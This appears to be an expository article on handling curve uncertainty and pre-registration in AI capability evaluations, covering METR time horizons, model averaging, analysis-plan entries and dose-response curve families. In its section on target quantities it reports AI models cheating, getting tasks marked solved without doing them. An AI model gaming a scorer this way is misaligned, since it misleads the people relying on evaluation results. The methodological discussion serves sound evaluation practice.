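# Handling model uncertainty in pre-specified analysis of AI capability scaling and evaluation results

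## Why the curve is uncertain when the plan is written

Evaluators of AI systems often need a number they cannot measure directly, such as the longest task a system can handle or the score its successor will reach. They estimate it by fitting a curve to the results they have. The curve is a statistical model, a formula that relates an input, such as task length, to a result, such as success rate. Usually several curves are plausible and nobody knows which is right. Statisticians call this model uncertainty, where "model" means the curve rather than the AI system being tested.

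Pre-specification means fixing the analysis in writing before seeing the results it will apply to. Clinical researchers do this because an analysis involves many choices, and each can change the answer. *A proposed framework for the pre-specification of statistical analysis methods*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, mentions which patients to include, which statistical model to use and how to handle missing data. It warns that running enough analyses is bound to produce a significant result. Preregistration is the public, time-stamped form of the same practice. AI research venues did not require it in 2025 (*Reproducibility*, 2025), though some researchers do it anyway. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol registered on 25 March 2026 for AI models that did not yet exist.

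Anyone who writes such a plan has to include something about the curve when they know least about it.

### Four relations that evaluators fit

The best-known of these curves relates success to task length. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI models software tasks that human engineers have been timed on, and fits a curve of success against human time. The curve gives a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. METR's collection need not include a task of exactly that length, so the estimate depends partly on the shape of the curve between the tasks it does include.

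Developers and evaluators also relate an AI model's score to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Suppose three small AI models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 10, 20 and 30 percent on a test. A straight line through those points predicts 50 percent for an AI model with a hundred times the compute of the largest. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 40 percent fits the same three points exactly but predicts a little under 39 percent. Predictions like these can influence safety decisions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed accurate forecasts of future AI models among the assumptions that developers should have to state and justify, and remarked that evaluators had no track record of making such forecasts.

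A dose is an input that evaluators set at several levels. The term comes from drug trials, but it also fits a number of attempts, an amount of fine-tuning data, or a token budget, which caps how much text an AI model may process while it works. Suppose a model solves 15 percent of its tasks on a budget of 10,000 tokens, 28 percent on 100,000, and 31 percent on a million, and evaluators want the smallest budget that gets it to 25 percent. That budget lies between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, but a curve that rises early in that range gives a lower estimate than one that rises late.

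The relation between capability and release date, which underlies most public claims about how fast AI is moving, is also uncertain. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) uses METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, to compare METR's exponential curve with a new one built from S-shaped pieces. The two give similar projections until about July 2026, after which the exponential keeps getting steeper and the other curve flattens. With so few points, Ge and colleagues could only check each curve against the data used to fit it, and they offered theirs as a plausible alternative without claiming to have refuted METR's. An evaluator writing a plan in late 2025 would have had little basis in the data for choosing between them.

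### Noise, parameters and the curve itself

An evaluator with a fitted curve can be wrong in several ways, and it helps to take the token budget again to separate them.

An AI model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and its success rate will shift a little with a different batch of tasks. This variation is sampling noise, and using more runs and more tasks reduces its effect on the average.

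Suppose the evaluators knew that success rises with the budget and then levels off, and knew the formula for the curve. They would still have to estimate how high it levels off and how quickly it gets there. Their estimates of these numbers, the curve's parameters, would be uncertain because the results are noisy. Statistical software routinely reports this uncertainty, usually as a confidence interval. The method used to compute a 95% interval should give an interval that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The percentage of repetitions in which it actually does is called the interval's coverage.

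All of that assumes the formula is right. Unlike the other two kinds, model uncertainty is doubt about the formula itself. In the compute example, training more AI models at the same three sizes would measure their scores more precisely but would not help the evaluators choose between the straight line and the S-shape. For that, they would need results at other sizes, often the ones they wanted to predict.

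Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, made the classic argument that analysts leave this doubt out. He divided a statistical model into its structure (roughly, the curve) and its parameters, and observed that analysts commonly search the data for a single best structure and then calculate as if it were known to be correct. Their intervals therefore include doubt about the parameters but not about the structure. When these intervals are badly calibrated, they are usually too narrow, and the people who rely on them hedge too little.

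One of his two main examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986 when a joint in a booster rocket failed. The night before, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would make the rubber O-rings in the joints fail. The forecast for the launch was 31°F. In 23 earlier flights the shuttle had never launched below 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F required extrapolating the curve beyond the range of the data.

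In 1989 another team had fitted a standard S-shaped curve of O-ring erosion against temperature. They estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that the probability of the primary O-ring in a given joint eroding at 31°F was between 0.5 and 1. Draper fitted six curves to data from the same flights. Three were S-shaped with slightly different formulas, one added the pressure used in leak tests, one added a squared term for temperature, and one gave temperature no effect, a view some people in the launch discussion had favoured.

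Apart from the no-effect line, the curves nearly coincided across the temperatures of the earlier flights, but at 31°F one of them gave a mean estimate of 0.97 and another gave 0.54. Draper then combined all six, weighting each by how well the data supported it, which left the no-effect line with almost no weight. The combined mean was 0.88, the same as the earlier team's, but the 90% interval now ran from 0.33 to 1. Draper calculated that relying on the single curve was equivalent to having about three observations at 31°F, when there were none, and that relying on the combination was equivalent to having about one.

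The extra width would not have changed the launch decision, since the risk was unacceptable on either analysis and Draper's version made the case against launching slightly stronger. It would matter a good deal to an evaluator who had to say whether a probability was above or below one half. Ge and colleagues ran into the same pattern with release dates, with close agreement where there are data and disagreement where there are none.

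### The dilemma

Evaluators can commit to one curve in the plan. This prevents them from choosing a curve to suit the results, but the curve may be wrong, and the interval they report doesn't account for that possibility. If the curve is wrong, collecting more data narrows the interval around a wrong value.

METR's original curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data without that assumption and found that, for AI models, difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. For some AI models with time horizons in that range, the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. The more flexible curve also predicted held-out results better on every score they used. This is decent evidence that the original intervals were too narrow for those AI models, though the true values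 are unknown.

Evaluators can instead wait for the results and choose the curve that fits best. Many good analysts do this, but they then use the data twice, once to choose the curve and once to calculate how sure they are. The chosen curve fits best partly because it matches the noise in this particular batch of results. The usual formulas for intervals and error rates are derived for a curve chosen beforehand, so they don't account for this selection.

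Draper reports a 1991 simulation in which Adams generated data with no relation between the outcome and any of the inputs, then applied 114 strategies for building a regression. The strategies variously selected inputs, transformed them and removed outliers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no relation, so on pure noise it should average 0.5. The average was below 0.01 for every strategy that included automatic selection of inputs, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic strategies. Analysts following recipes close to those in textbooks would routinely have reported strong findings in noise.

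Adams's strategies had between 5 and 30 inputs to pick from. An evaluator with one input and four or five curves has far fewer options, so the distortion should usually be milder. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026) show in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* that when economists add analyses to a preregistered study after seeing the data, conventional intervals for the added results can be invalid even if nobody is manipulating anything, because readers see those results only when the data prompted somebody to report them.

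Choosing the curve on one part of the data and computing the interval on the rest avoids using the same data twice, but the interval can still have poor coverage because the choice may be wrong. Kabaila and Mainzer (2017), in *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection*, separate these two problems with a thought experiment. An analyst uses one data set to choose between a full statistical model and a simpler version of it, then computes the interval from a second data set produced by an identical experiment. Because the second data set played no part in the choice, any missing coverage comes from choosing the wrong model. Any further coverage lost by computing the interval from the first data set instead comes from using that data twice.

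In most of the cases they plotted, choosing the wrong model did more of the damage. This happened when the quantity of interest was strongly correlated with the term that the simpler model leaves out. They studied a choice between two linear regressions, and the balance may differ for S-shaped curves and small samples. Still, the result suggests that pre-specification is a less complete remedy than people sometimes suppose. Writing "we will use the best-fitting curve" into the plan prevents the analyst from picking whichever curve gives a preferred result, but the rule can still select the wrong curve, and the interval will still be calculated as if the selected curve were certain to be right.

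### Fixing a procedure in advance

Björn Bornkamp, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, took up this dilemma in *Viewpoint* (2015), a short article for his own field. He starts from the point that an interval is not guaranteed to have its stated coverage after model selection. He then considers what pre-specification can contribute and presents model averaging as a way to ease the problem.

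An analysis plan can pre-specify a procedure for handling several curves instead of a single curve. *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (Schorning, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works in trials that look for the right dose of a drug, where statisticians should name the curve at the design stage but have only limited information about how patients respond. Before the trial starts, they list the admissible curves, called the candidate set. Once the results are in, they either select one curve from the set or average across the curves.

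Model selection means choosing one curve from the candidate set and reporting its result. The choice follows a stated rule, such as a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Model averaging means combining the results of several curves, with more weight on those that the data support better. In the compute example, selection would give either 50 percent or just under 39 percent, while averaging with equal weights would give a little over 44 percent. Neither curve predicts that average, so it needs an interval wide enough to show how far apart the curves are.

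Schorning and colleagues note that a single selected curve is easier to interpret and explain than an average, but that its intervals cover the truth less often than they should if the analyst ignores the selection. Averaging typically gives wider and more adequate intervals. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* objects to selection because relying on the top-scoring candidate alone suggests complete certainty that it is appropriate and the others are not.

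Not every analysis needs to account for model uncertainty. Buckland, Burnham and Augustin (1997), in *Model selection*, argued for including the uncertainty from choosing a model when the analyst used the data to choose it and the estimate is sensitive to that choice. If every plausible curve gives nearly the same time horizon, an evaluator can say so and report only one curve.

Averaging also doesn't help when every candidate curve is wrong in the same direction, and evaluators cannot solve this by including every possible curve. Draper illustrated why with a sequence of ten yes-or-no results. A fully general description of how such a sequence could arise needs more than a thousand separate numbers, far too many to estimate from ten observations. Evaluators therefore have to use their knowledge of the subject to choose a short list of curves before the results come in.

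## What an analysis plan for an AI evaluation fixes

An analysis plan lists the admissible curves, but evaluators have to make other decisions before they can fit any of them. They have to decide which quantity to estimate, which AI model to test, what resources it may use and how to score its output. Changing any of these decisions changes the data used to fit the curves.

A short plan for the token-budget evaluation might contain these entries:

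| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The smallest token budget at which the AI model solves 25 percent of the tasks, with cheating runs counted as failures |
| AI model version | The developer's full version name, checked at every call |
| Prompts and budgets | The exact prompt text; five budgets from 10,000 to a million tokens; six runs per task at each |
| Scoring | An automatic test for each task; two people review any run flagged as cheating |
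| Exclusions | Repeat a run once if the server fails; if a task proves faulty, drop it at every budget |
| Candidate curves | A straight line, an S-shape with a ceiling, and a curve that rises quickly and then levels off |
| Choosing or weighting | Average the three, with more weight on curves that fit well with few parameters |
| Decision rule | Run later evaluations at the upper end of the 95% interval; if that exceeds a million tokens, test ten million as well |
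| Exploratory | Differences between types of task |

### The target quantity

The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact number that the evaluators want to estimate. Its definition includes how they count irregular runs. Two teams can agree on the AI model, the tasks and the curve and still estimate different things if they haven't agreed on the estimand.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on how cheating is scored. In some runs, the model got a task marked as solved without properly doing it. In June 2026, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, about 71 hours if they are excluded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The two larger figures shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since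 May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. But the choice of how to score cheating clearly matters more here than most refinements of the curve could.

In an invented example, an AI model makes 100 runs at eight-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, failing 30 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard the cheating runs (40 of the remaining 70), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot.

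Runs in which the AI model cheats can reasonably be counted as failures, counted as successes, or discarded, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A company deciding how much work to hand over will want cheating to count as failure, since it doesn't get the work. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scorer by any means. Discarding the runs is harder to interpret because it can bias the result. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, discarding those runs removes failures and makes it look more capable than it is.

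No rule for selecting curves can determine which count to use, because fit scores are only comparable between curves fitted to the same data, and here changing the count changes the data. If the evaluators don't fix the count before they see the results, they can follow the rest of the plan exactly and still choose among three answers.

Blank answers raise the same problem. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared what six AI models tell patients and doctors about matched clinical cases, scoring each answer from 0 to 4 for the harm done by omissions. GPT-5.2 returned some blanks, nearly all of them to doctors. It appeared to withhold more from doctors, by 0.52 points, when blanks were scored 4, but more from patients, by 0.41 points, when they were excluded. The registration excluded blanks, which determined which result to use.

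### Versions, prompts and budgets

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a plan template for behavioural experiments on AI systems, and much of it also applies to capability evaluations. Researchers using the template record the full version name, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than "GPT-4", and the access date, because a provider can change how a system behaves without changing its name. For models with downloadable weights, they record the exact file and any compression applied to it.

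Software can enforce part of this. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used a program that compared the model name returned after every call with the registered name and stopped if they differed. A matching name still doesn't fully prove that the intended model ran. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, used a model whose settings file did not match its stored weights. An older version of the software that ran it would have silently discarded the mismatched weights, so the plan should also specify the version of that software.

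The plan also needs the prompts word for word, since small changes in wording can alter the model's behaviour. Vaccaro adds a requirement to disclose how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand, which evaluators could easily overlook. Trying fifteen prompts is often good preparation, but readers need to know the number because the researchers may have kept the fifteenth for producing the pattern they expected.

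Evaluators can limit the damage by preparing on separate tasks. METR chooses and adjusts its scaffold, the software that gives the AI model tools and manages its steps, on a small development set. It then makes six independent runs at each task in a larger test set.

Budgets need particular care when they are the variable being studied. Xu and Chen found that in 7 of 12 comparisons, an AI model was more accurate with reasoning turned off than with reasoning under a token cap, mainly because capped runs often left no answer the scoring program could read. Gringras may have had a similar problem, since 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank outputs in the main run had used the entire allowance of 2,048 tokens. In such cases, a curve of success against budget combines how well the AI model solves problems with how often it finishes its answer. Evaluators who want to measure only one of these have to say so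 when they define the target quantity.

### Scoring and exclusions

Many evaluations use another AI model as the judge. The plan has to name the judge's version and include its instructions, because the instructions can strongly affect the scores. Gringras had two AI judges score the same 767 answers. One gave an average omission score of 0.15 and the other gave 1.06. The more lenient judge gave a zero to 477 of the 551 answers in which the stricter one found some harm.

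The lenient judge's instructions capped the score at 1 whenever an answer offered the user a practical next step, so a refusal that referred the user to an emergency department could be judged leniently. Two doctors who used the same instructions agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the instructions and would remain with a different judge.

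Zhang used two judges from different companies and registered in advance that if they disagreed on more than 25 percent of outputs in any part of the study, a person would review every disputed case before the results came out. The 25 percent threshold is a matter of judgement, but because Zhang fixed it beforehand, nobody could call for a review only when the verdicts were unwelcome.

Exclusion rules cover refusals, unreadable answers and technical failures. Under the rules described in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, researchers rerun an invalid answer once with identical settings, drop it if it fails again, and set aside any AI model that gives more than 50 percent invalid answers. A plan can also specify changes that depend on pilot results. In an example from Vaccaro, researchers give the AI model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below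 20 percent, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90 percent. This is still pre-specification because the researchers write down both the triggers and the responses before the pilot.

A plan can follow all of this advice and still describe a broken evaluation. Xu and Chen began with a search for better settings around a small AI model, and an improvement from that search had held up on new questions. An audit then found that the program had been sending the model the reference answers. Repeating the experiment could not reveal this, because every repeat used the same program. Inspecting the inputs helped, as did comparing the scores with those of trivial strategies, such as always giving the same answer. Evaluators can write checks like these into the plan, with a rule for what happens if one fails.

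### Curves, decisions and exploratory results

Existing templates for AI studies give little space to curves. The one in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* has a field for the precise statistical tests but none for a list of curves, so evaluators who fit curves have to add one. The list needs more than names, because "an S-shaped curve" does not specify whether the ceiling is fixed at 100 percent, whether the input is tokens or the logarithm of tokens, or what the evaluators will do if the software fails to find a fit. The plan also needs to fix technical settings such as regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values for a curve's parameters. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, and the correction changed its published measurements.

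The next entry is the rule for choosing among the curves or weighting them. It has to be specific enough that two people with the same data would get the same result, even when two curves score almost equally or one gives an impossible estimate.

The decision rule specifies what the evaluators will conclude from each possible result, but it can easily be ambiguous. For clinical cases in which caution was the right response, Gringras registered both a target of at most 1 for omission harm and a rule that the upper end of the interval should be at most 1.5. The average was 1.15, which missed the target, but the interval of 0.94 to 1.37 met the rule. Gringras reports both results and counts the hypothesis as supported. That is reasonable because the rule was the formal criterion, but registering only one criterion would have avoided the ambiguity.

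Evaluators can also check in advance whether the decision rule could ever give a positive answer. Another of Gringras's hypotheses was that AI models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they tell doctors and what they tell patients. The test included only five AI models, so a significant result needed a rank correlation above 0.90. The observed correlation of 0.10 doesn't support the hypothesis, but with so few models it couldn't rule out a strong relation either. Anyone fitting a trend to a handful of AI models has the same problem.

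Any analysis outside these commitments is exploratory. Evaluators can still report it, and it may be the most interesting part of the study, but they label it as prompted by the data. Vaccaro applies the same discipline to robustness checks. Researchers who plan to repeat an analysis on several AI models or prompts list all of them beforehand and report all of them afterwards, because three results from three planned checks are much better evidence than the best three from six.

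### Cheap reruns and known results

A clinical researcher who wants to try another version of a trial has to recruit more patients, but an AI evaluator can often change a line of text and have new results within minutes. To show what this freedom allows, Vaccaro ran a simulation about anchoring, the tendency to guess closer to a number one has just seen.

Vaccaro combined nine AI models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher might defend. For each one, she calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls guesses toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The AI models' scores ranged from below zero, where guesses moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A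 researcher could pick three AI models from different families that all behaved like people and present their agreement as a sign of robustness.

The simulation doesn't establish whether AI models are prone to anchoring, and Vaccaro doesn't claim that it does. It also can't show how often a search through specifications produces a false finding, because nobody knows the true value for each specification. Adams's regressions on pure noise could show this, because every relation found in them was false.

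Some of the spread probably reflects real differences, since an anchor's effect may well vary across the nine AI models and the five questions. Of the six things that Vaccaro varied, only the treatment of outliers is purely a choice about analysis. The others also change what the experiment measures, so part of the variation arises because the target quantities are undefined. A plan can deal with that part by naming the AI models, questions and prompts to which its claim applies.

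Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Their doubt makes sense if others will rerun the experiment under many conditions. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them, and that published code reproduces only the version the researchers kept. Her reply seems right for most evaluations, where readers see one set of results and few have the time or money to try alternatives.

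Evaluators may also have seen results before they write their plan, and better record-keeping cannot prevent this. A drug company can write its plan before any patient in the trial has taken the drug. But a public AI model may already have published scores on the tasks an evaluator plans to use, and the evaluator can run those tasks privately at any time. Zhang locked each plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash makes later tampering visible, but it cannot show that nobody had looked at results before the file was locked.

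### Committing to the next release

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers develop their procedure on existing AI models and register it, together with a rule for which future AI models are eligible. They then run the decisive analysis on the first eligible model to be released. Because that model did not exist when they registered the procedure, they cannot have tuned the procedure to its output.

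The rule for which models qualify must be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. In their own registration, the researchers named four providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) and excluded small and special-purpose versions.

To test the protocol, the researchers played the part of someone p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. They used two tasks in which the desired result was false. In one, AI models sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, into human-written and AI-written. In the other, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a hack as successful if a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written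 or picked the later day at least 53 percent of the time.

They ran the configurations on 14 AI models that were already out, registered the study on 25 March 2026, and then ran the same configurations on six later releases. The confirmatory result came from Grok 4.20, which was listed on 31 March. Of the seven hacks that had worked on GPT-5.4, the release just before it, only one still worked on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 AI models, 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (73.9 percent) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7 percent) stopped working on the next release.

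GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of earlier AI models. Including it did not make the protocol look better. Replacing it with GPT 5.3 Chat, the most recent AI model on the list, gives five successful hacks by the published scores, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20.

For the diaries, 72.7 percent of hacks disappeared at the next release, but this may show little more than that lucky results seldom repeat. An AI model that picked days at random would choose the later day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31 percent of attempts, so about 69 percent of purely lucky hacks would disappear anyway. This is still useful protection, since p-hackers rely on luck, but new diaries might have provided it without a new AI model. The figure for the reviews is based on only 23 hacks, and its 95% interval runs from 53.5 to 87.5 percent.

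Waiting for a newer AI model and then starting work would not give the same protection. At least one hack worked on four of the six later releases, so a researcher who was free to search would probably have found it. The wait under the protocol was also short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day during the period studied.

In both tasks the AI model was a measuring instrument, whereas in a capability evaluation it is the thing being measured. Evaluators expect the next release to score differently, so a changed score doesn't show whether the earlier one was sound. They can still commit to the procedure, including the curve. Committing before the next release suits forecasts especially well, because they are about that release. It doesn't help someone assessing an AI model that is already public, who has to rely on something like unseen tasks instead.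 Xu and Chen froze each of their plans before running anything on the data kept for replication and testing. They acknowledge that waiting for the next release is the stronger standard, because their approach fixes the rules but doesn't prevent earlier tuning to a particular AI model.

### When the analysis departs from the plan

When practical problems arise, researchers depart from their registered plans. Gringras disclosed several such deviations in IatroBench. The most consequential affected a test of whether each AI model's typical omission score was above 0.5.

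| | Registered | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot data | Not used in the main analysis | 540 of 785 scores came from a pilot |
| System prompt | None | A generic one-sentence prompt |
| Blank answers in the test | Excluded | Scored 4, the worst possible |
| Unit compared in the test | Clinical scenario | Individual answer |
| AI models above 0.5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the analysis as carried out, all six AI models passed, with p-values below 0.0001. Under the registered test, GPT-5.2 did not pass, with a p-value of 0.08. The treatment of blanks probably explains much of the difference, because GPT-5.2's average omission score was 1.13 with its 18 blanks included and 0.64 without them. Gringras lists the hypothesis as supported and gives the registered result beside it. For readers relying on the registration, the finding is that five of the six models passed.

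Disclosure lets readers judge each deviation separately. The pilot data look less worrying in the comparison of the two judges. In the pilot, the lenient judge gave a zero to 84 percent of the answers that the strict judge marked as harmful, compared with 91 percent in the main run. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether the system prompt mattered, and finding out would require new runs without it.

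Researchers can also downgrade their own results. Xu and Chen failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication run of their fourth study, and noted the lapse only after they knew the results. They now label everything in that study as descriptive. Most readers would not demand this for a record-keeping lapse, but it removes any suspicion that they judged the lapse by whether they liked the results.

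A 2026 randomised trial with 153 participants is a harder case. It tested whether help from AI models improves novices' performance in biology. The investigators found no significant effect on the primary endpoint, the main outcome they had chosen in advance. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which they chose after the fact. This kind of model combines starting assumptions with the data to estimate how probable different effect sizes are.

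The two analyses of the same participants have different standing. The primary endpoint result is the trial's confirmatory one, and it means that the trial did not detect an effect, not that there is none. The Bayesian model may well describe the size of a possible effect better than "not significant" does, but the investigators could still choose its starting assumptions and its way of combining outcomes after they could see the data. If they had put the model in the plan, it could have been as confirmatory as the primary test. It is now best used to propose what the next trial should register.

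### Dated amendments

The strongest practical complaint about fixed plans is that they can oblige evaluators to report an analysis they now know to be poor, because running an evaluation often teaches its designers something about the tasks. Vaccaro concedes that this sometimes happens. Evaluators of AI systems are especially likely to face this problem because their subject changes so quickly. METR says that its runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. A team that wrote its plan before cheating by AI models became common might have no rule for handling it.

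Analysis plans usually allow changes but require a record of them. When Zhang finds a flaw in a registered criterion after running an experiment, Zhang keeps the original file unchanged and creates a new version with its own hash and label. Any results published under the new version state the deviation. Xu and Chen go further by recording in their addenda what they had already seen when they wrote them.

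That last detail largely determines how much an amendment weakens the analysis. If the evaluators discover a faulty task before looking at any scores, they can drop it and the analysis remains confirmatory. If they discover it while investigating why an AI model did unexpectedly badly, dropping it may still be correct, but the scores have influenced which tasks they inspected. They should then report the original analysis as well, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the amendment.

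Sometimes evaluators cannot run the original analysis. GPT-5.2 did not support the temperature setting (a control on the randomness of its output) that Gringras had planned to use, so the study used the default. In such cases, evaluators can only give a dated explanation. When they report two analyses, people who want a single number may pick the one they prefer, so evaluators should state in the amendment which result they consider the better estimate and why.

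An amendment that adds a curve deserves more suspicion than one that removes a broken task. Evaluators can confirm that a task is broken by checking it against its specification, without looking at how the AI model performed on it. But they usually add a curve because the registered ones fit badly, so the data that prompted the addition will also appear to support it.

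## Choosing the set of candidate curves

Evaluators need a good list of candidate curves before they see the results, because a curve added afterward deserves suspicion. To choose the list, they need to know what shapes each formula can produce and which of its parameters they can estimate from their data.

*Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2013) expresses dose-response curves as θ₀ + θ₁·f(d), where d is the dose, θ₀ sets the baseline, θ₁ sets the size of the effect, and f is the shape. Candidate curves differ mainly in f, which is also the part evaluators know least about beforehand.

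### The main families

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | e + s·d | A straight line |
| Quadratic | e + s·d + q·d² | A single arch or valley |
| Emax | e + g·d / (m + d) | Steepest at the start, then levelling off |
| Sigmoid Emax | e + g·d^b / (m^b + d^b) | If b is above 1, a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau |
| Logistic with floor and ceiling | L + (A − L) / (1 + exp(−s·(x − x₀))) | An S between two flat levels |
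| Power law | a·x^(−c) | A fall towards zero that keeps slowing |
| Power law with a floor | f + a·x^(−c) | The same fall, but towards the level f |
| Power law with one break | f + a·x^(−c)·(1 + (x/x₁)^(1/w))^(−v·w) | Two power laws joined by a bend |
| Free values | One number per dose | Separate points with no assumed shape |

In the linear curve, e is the result at dose zero and s is the change per unit of dose. The quadratic adds q, which bends the line. If s is positive and q is negative, the curve peaks at d = −s/(2q) and then falls, so it suits an input that can do harm in excess. Both curves go below 0 or above 100 percent if evaluators extend them far enough.

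The parameters of an Emax (short for "maximum effect") curve are the baseline e, the largest gain g, and the dose m that produces half of that gain. In the token-budget example, an Emax curve with a baseline of zero, a plateau of 31.3 percent and a half-way dose of 10,900 tokens comes within half a percentage point of all three results (15 percent at 10,000 tokens, 28 percent at 100,000 and 31 percent at a million). It reaches 25 percent at about 43,000 tokens.

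The sigmoid Emax adds a parameter, b, which controls steepness. If b is 1, the curve is an ordinary Emax, and the dose has to grow 81-fold to take the effect from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum. If b is 2, a ninefold increase is enough. Schorning and colleagues write m^b as a single parameter, so the half-way dose is the b-th root of that parameter. In one of their simulated curves, the parameter is 4 and b is 5, so the half-way dose is about 1.3.

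The logistic curve is common for benchmark scores, usually with x as the logarithm of compute or another input. Its parameters are the floor L, the ceiling A, the midpoint x₀ and the steepness s. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that runs from 0 to 100 percent but notes that the true floor may not be 0 and the true ceiling may not be 100. Random guessing earns 25 percent on average on four-option questions, and errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100 percent.

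Power laws describe quantities that fall as the input grows, such as an error rate. The curve's height at x = 1 is a, and c sets how fast it falls. With c = 0.3, each tenfold increase in x halves the error. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The floor f is the error that remains however large x gets.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) allows the line to bend. In a curve with one break, x₁ is the position of the bend, v is the change in steepness there, and w controls how gradual the bend is. The curve falls more steeply after the bend if v is positive and less steeply if v is negative. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) instead uses the sum of two falling power laws and a floor. With positive coefficients, that sum can only become shallower, because the slower-falling term eventually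 dominates.

The last family, which statisticians call the ANOVA (analysis of variance) model, gives each dose its own value. To read off a dose they did not test, evaluators need a rule for joining the points. In the token-budget example, straight lines between the points give 79,000 tokens for 25 percent if the horizontal axis shows tokens, and 59,000 if it shows the logarithm of tokens. The Emax curve gave 43,000 from the same results. The plan therefore has to fix both the scale of the input and the rule for joining points.

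### The same curve in drug trials and AI evaluation

Drug researchers and AI evaluators have been using the same S-shaped curve under different names. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the sigmoid Emax shape by d^b, then write the power as an exponential, using natural logarithms:

d^b / (m^b + d^b) = 1 / (1 + (m/d)^b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(log d − log m)))

The last expression is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose, with its midpoint at log m and steepness b.

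Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time-horizon curve. They model an AI model's chance of success at a task of length t as a logistic function of β·(log h − log t), where h is the 50% time horizon. The same steps turn this into:

success = h^β / (h^β + t^β), so failure = t^β / (h^β + t^β)

The failure rate is exactly a sigmoid Emax curve with task length as the dose, and the success rate is one minus the failure rate. The 50% time horizon corresponds to m, the dose that gives half the maximal effect, and β corresponds to b.

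The formula also links horizons at different success rates. METR (2026) gives the task length for a success rate p as h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.77 and 1. On curves this shallow, success falls from 90% to 10% as tasks become 81 to about 290 times longer.

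The midpoint of METR's original curve equals the 50% horizon only because that curve runs from 100 percent success to zero. On a test with a 25 percent guessing floor and a 95 percent ceiling, the midpoint is at 60 percent success. With β equal to 1, success falls to 50 percent on tasks 1.8 times as long as those at the midpoint. An evaluator who reports the midpoint as the 50% horizon would therefore understate the horizon considerably.

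Fixing both ends of the success curve can also distort horizon estimates. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom separately. An AI model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere.

### Curves for repeated attempts

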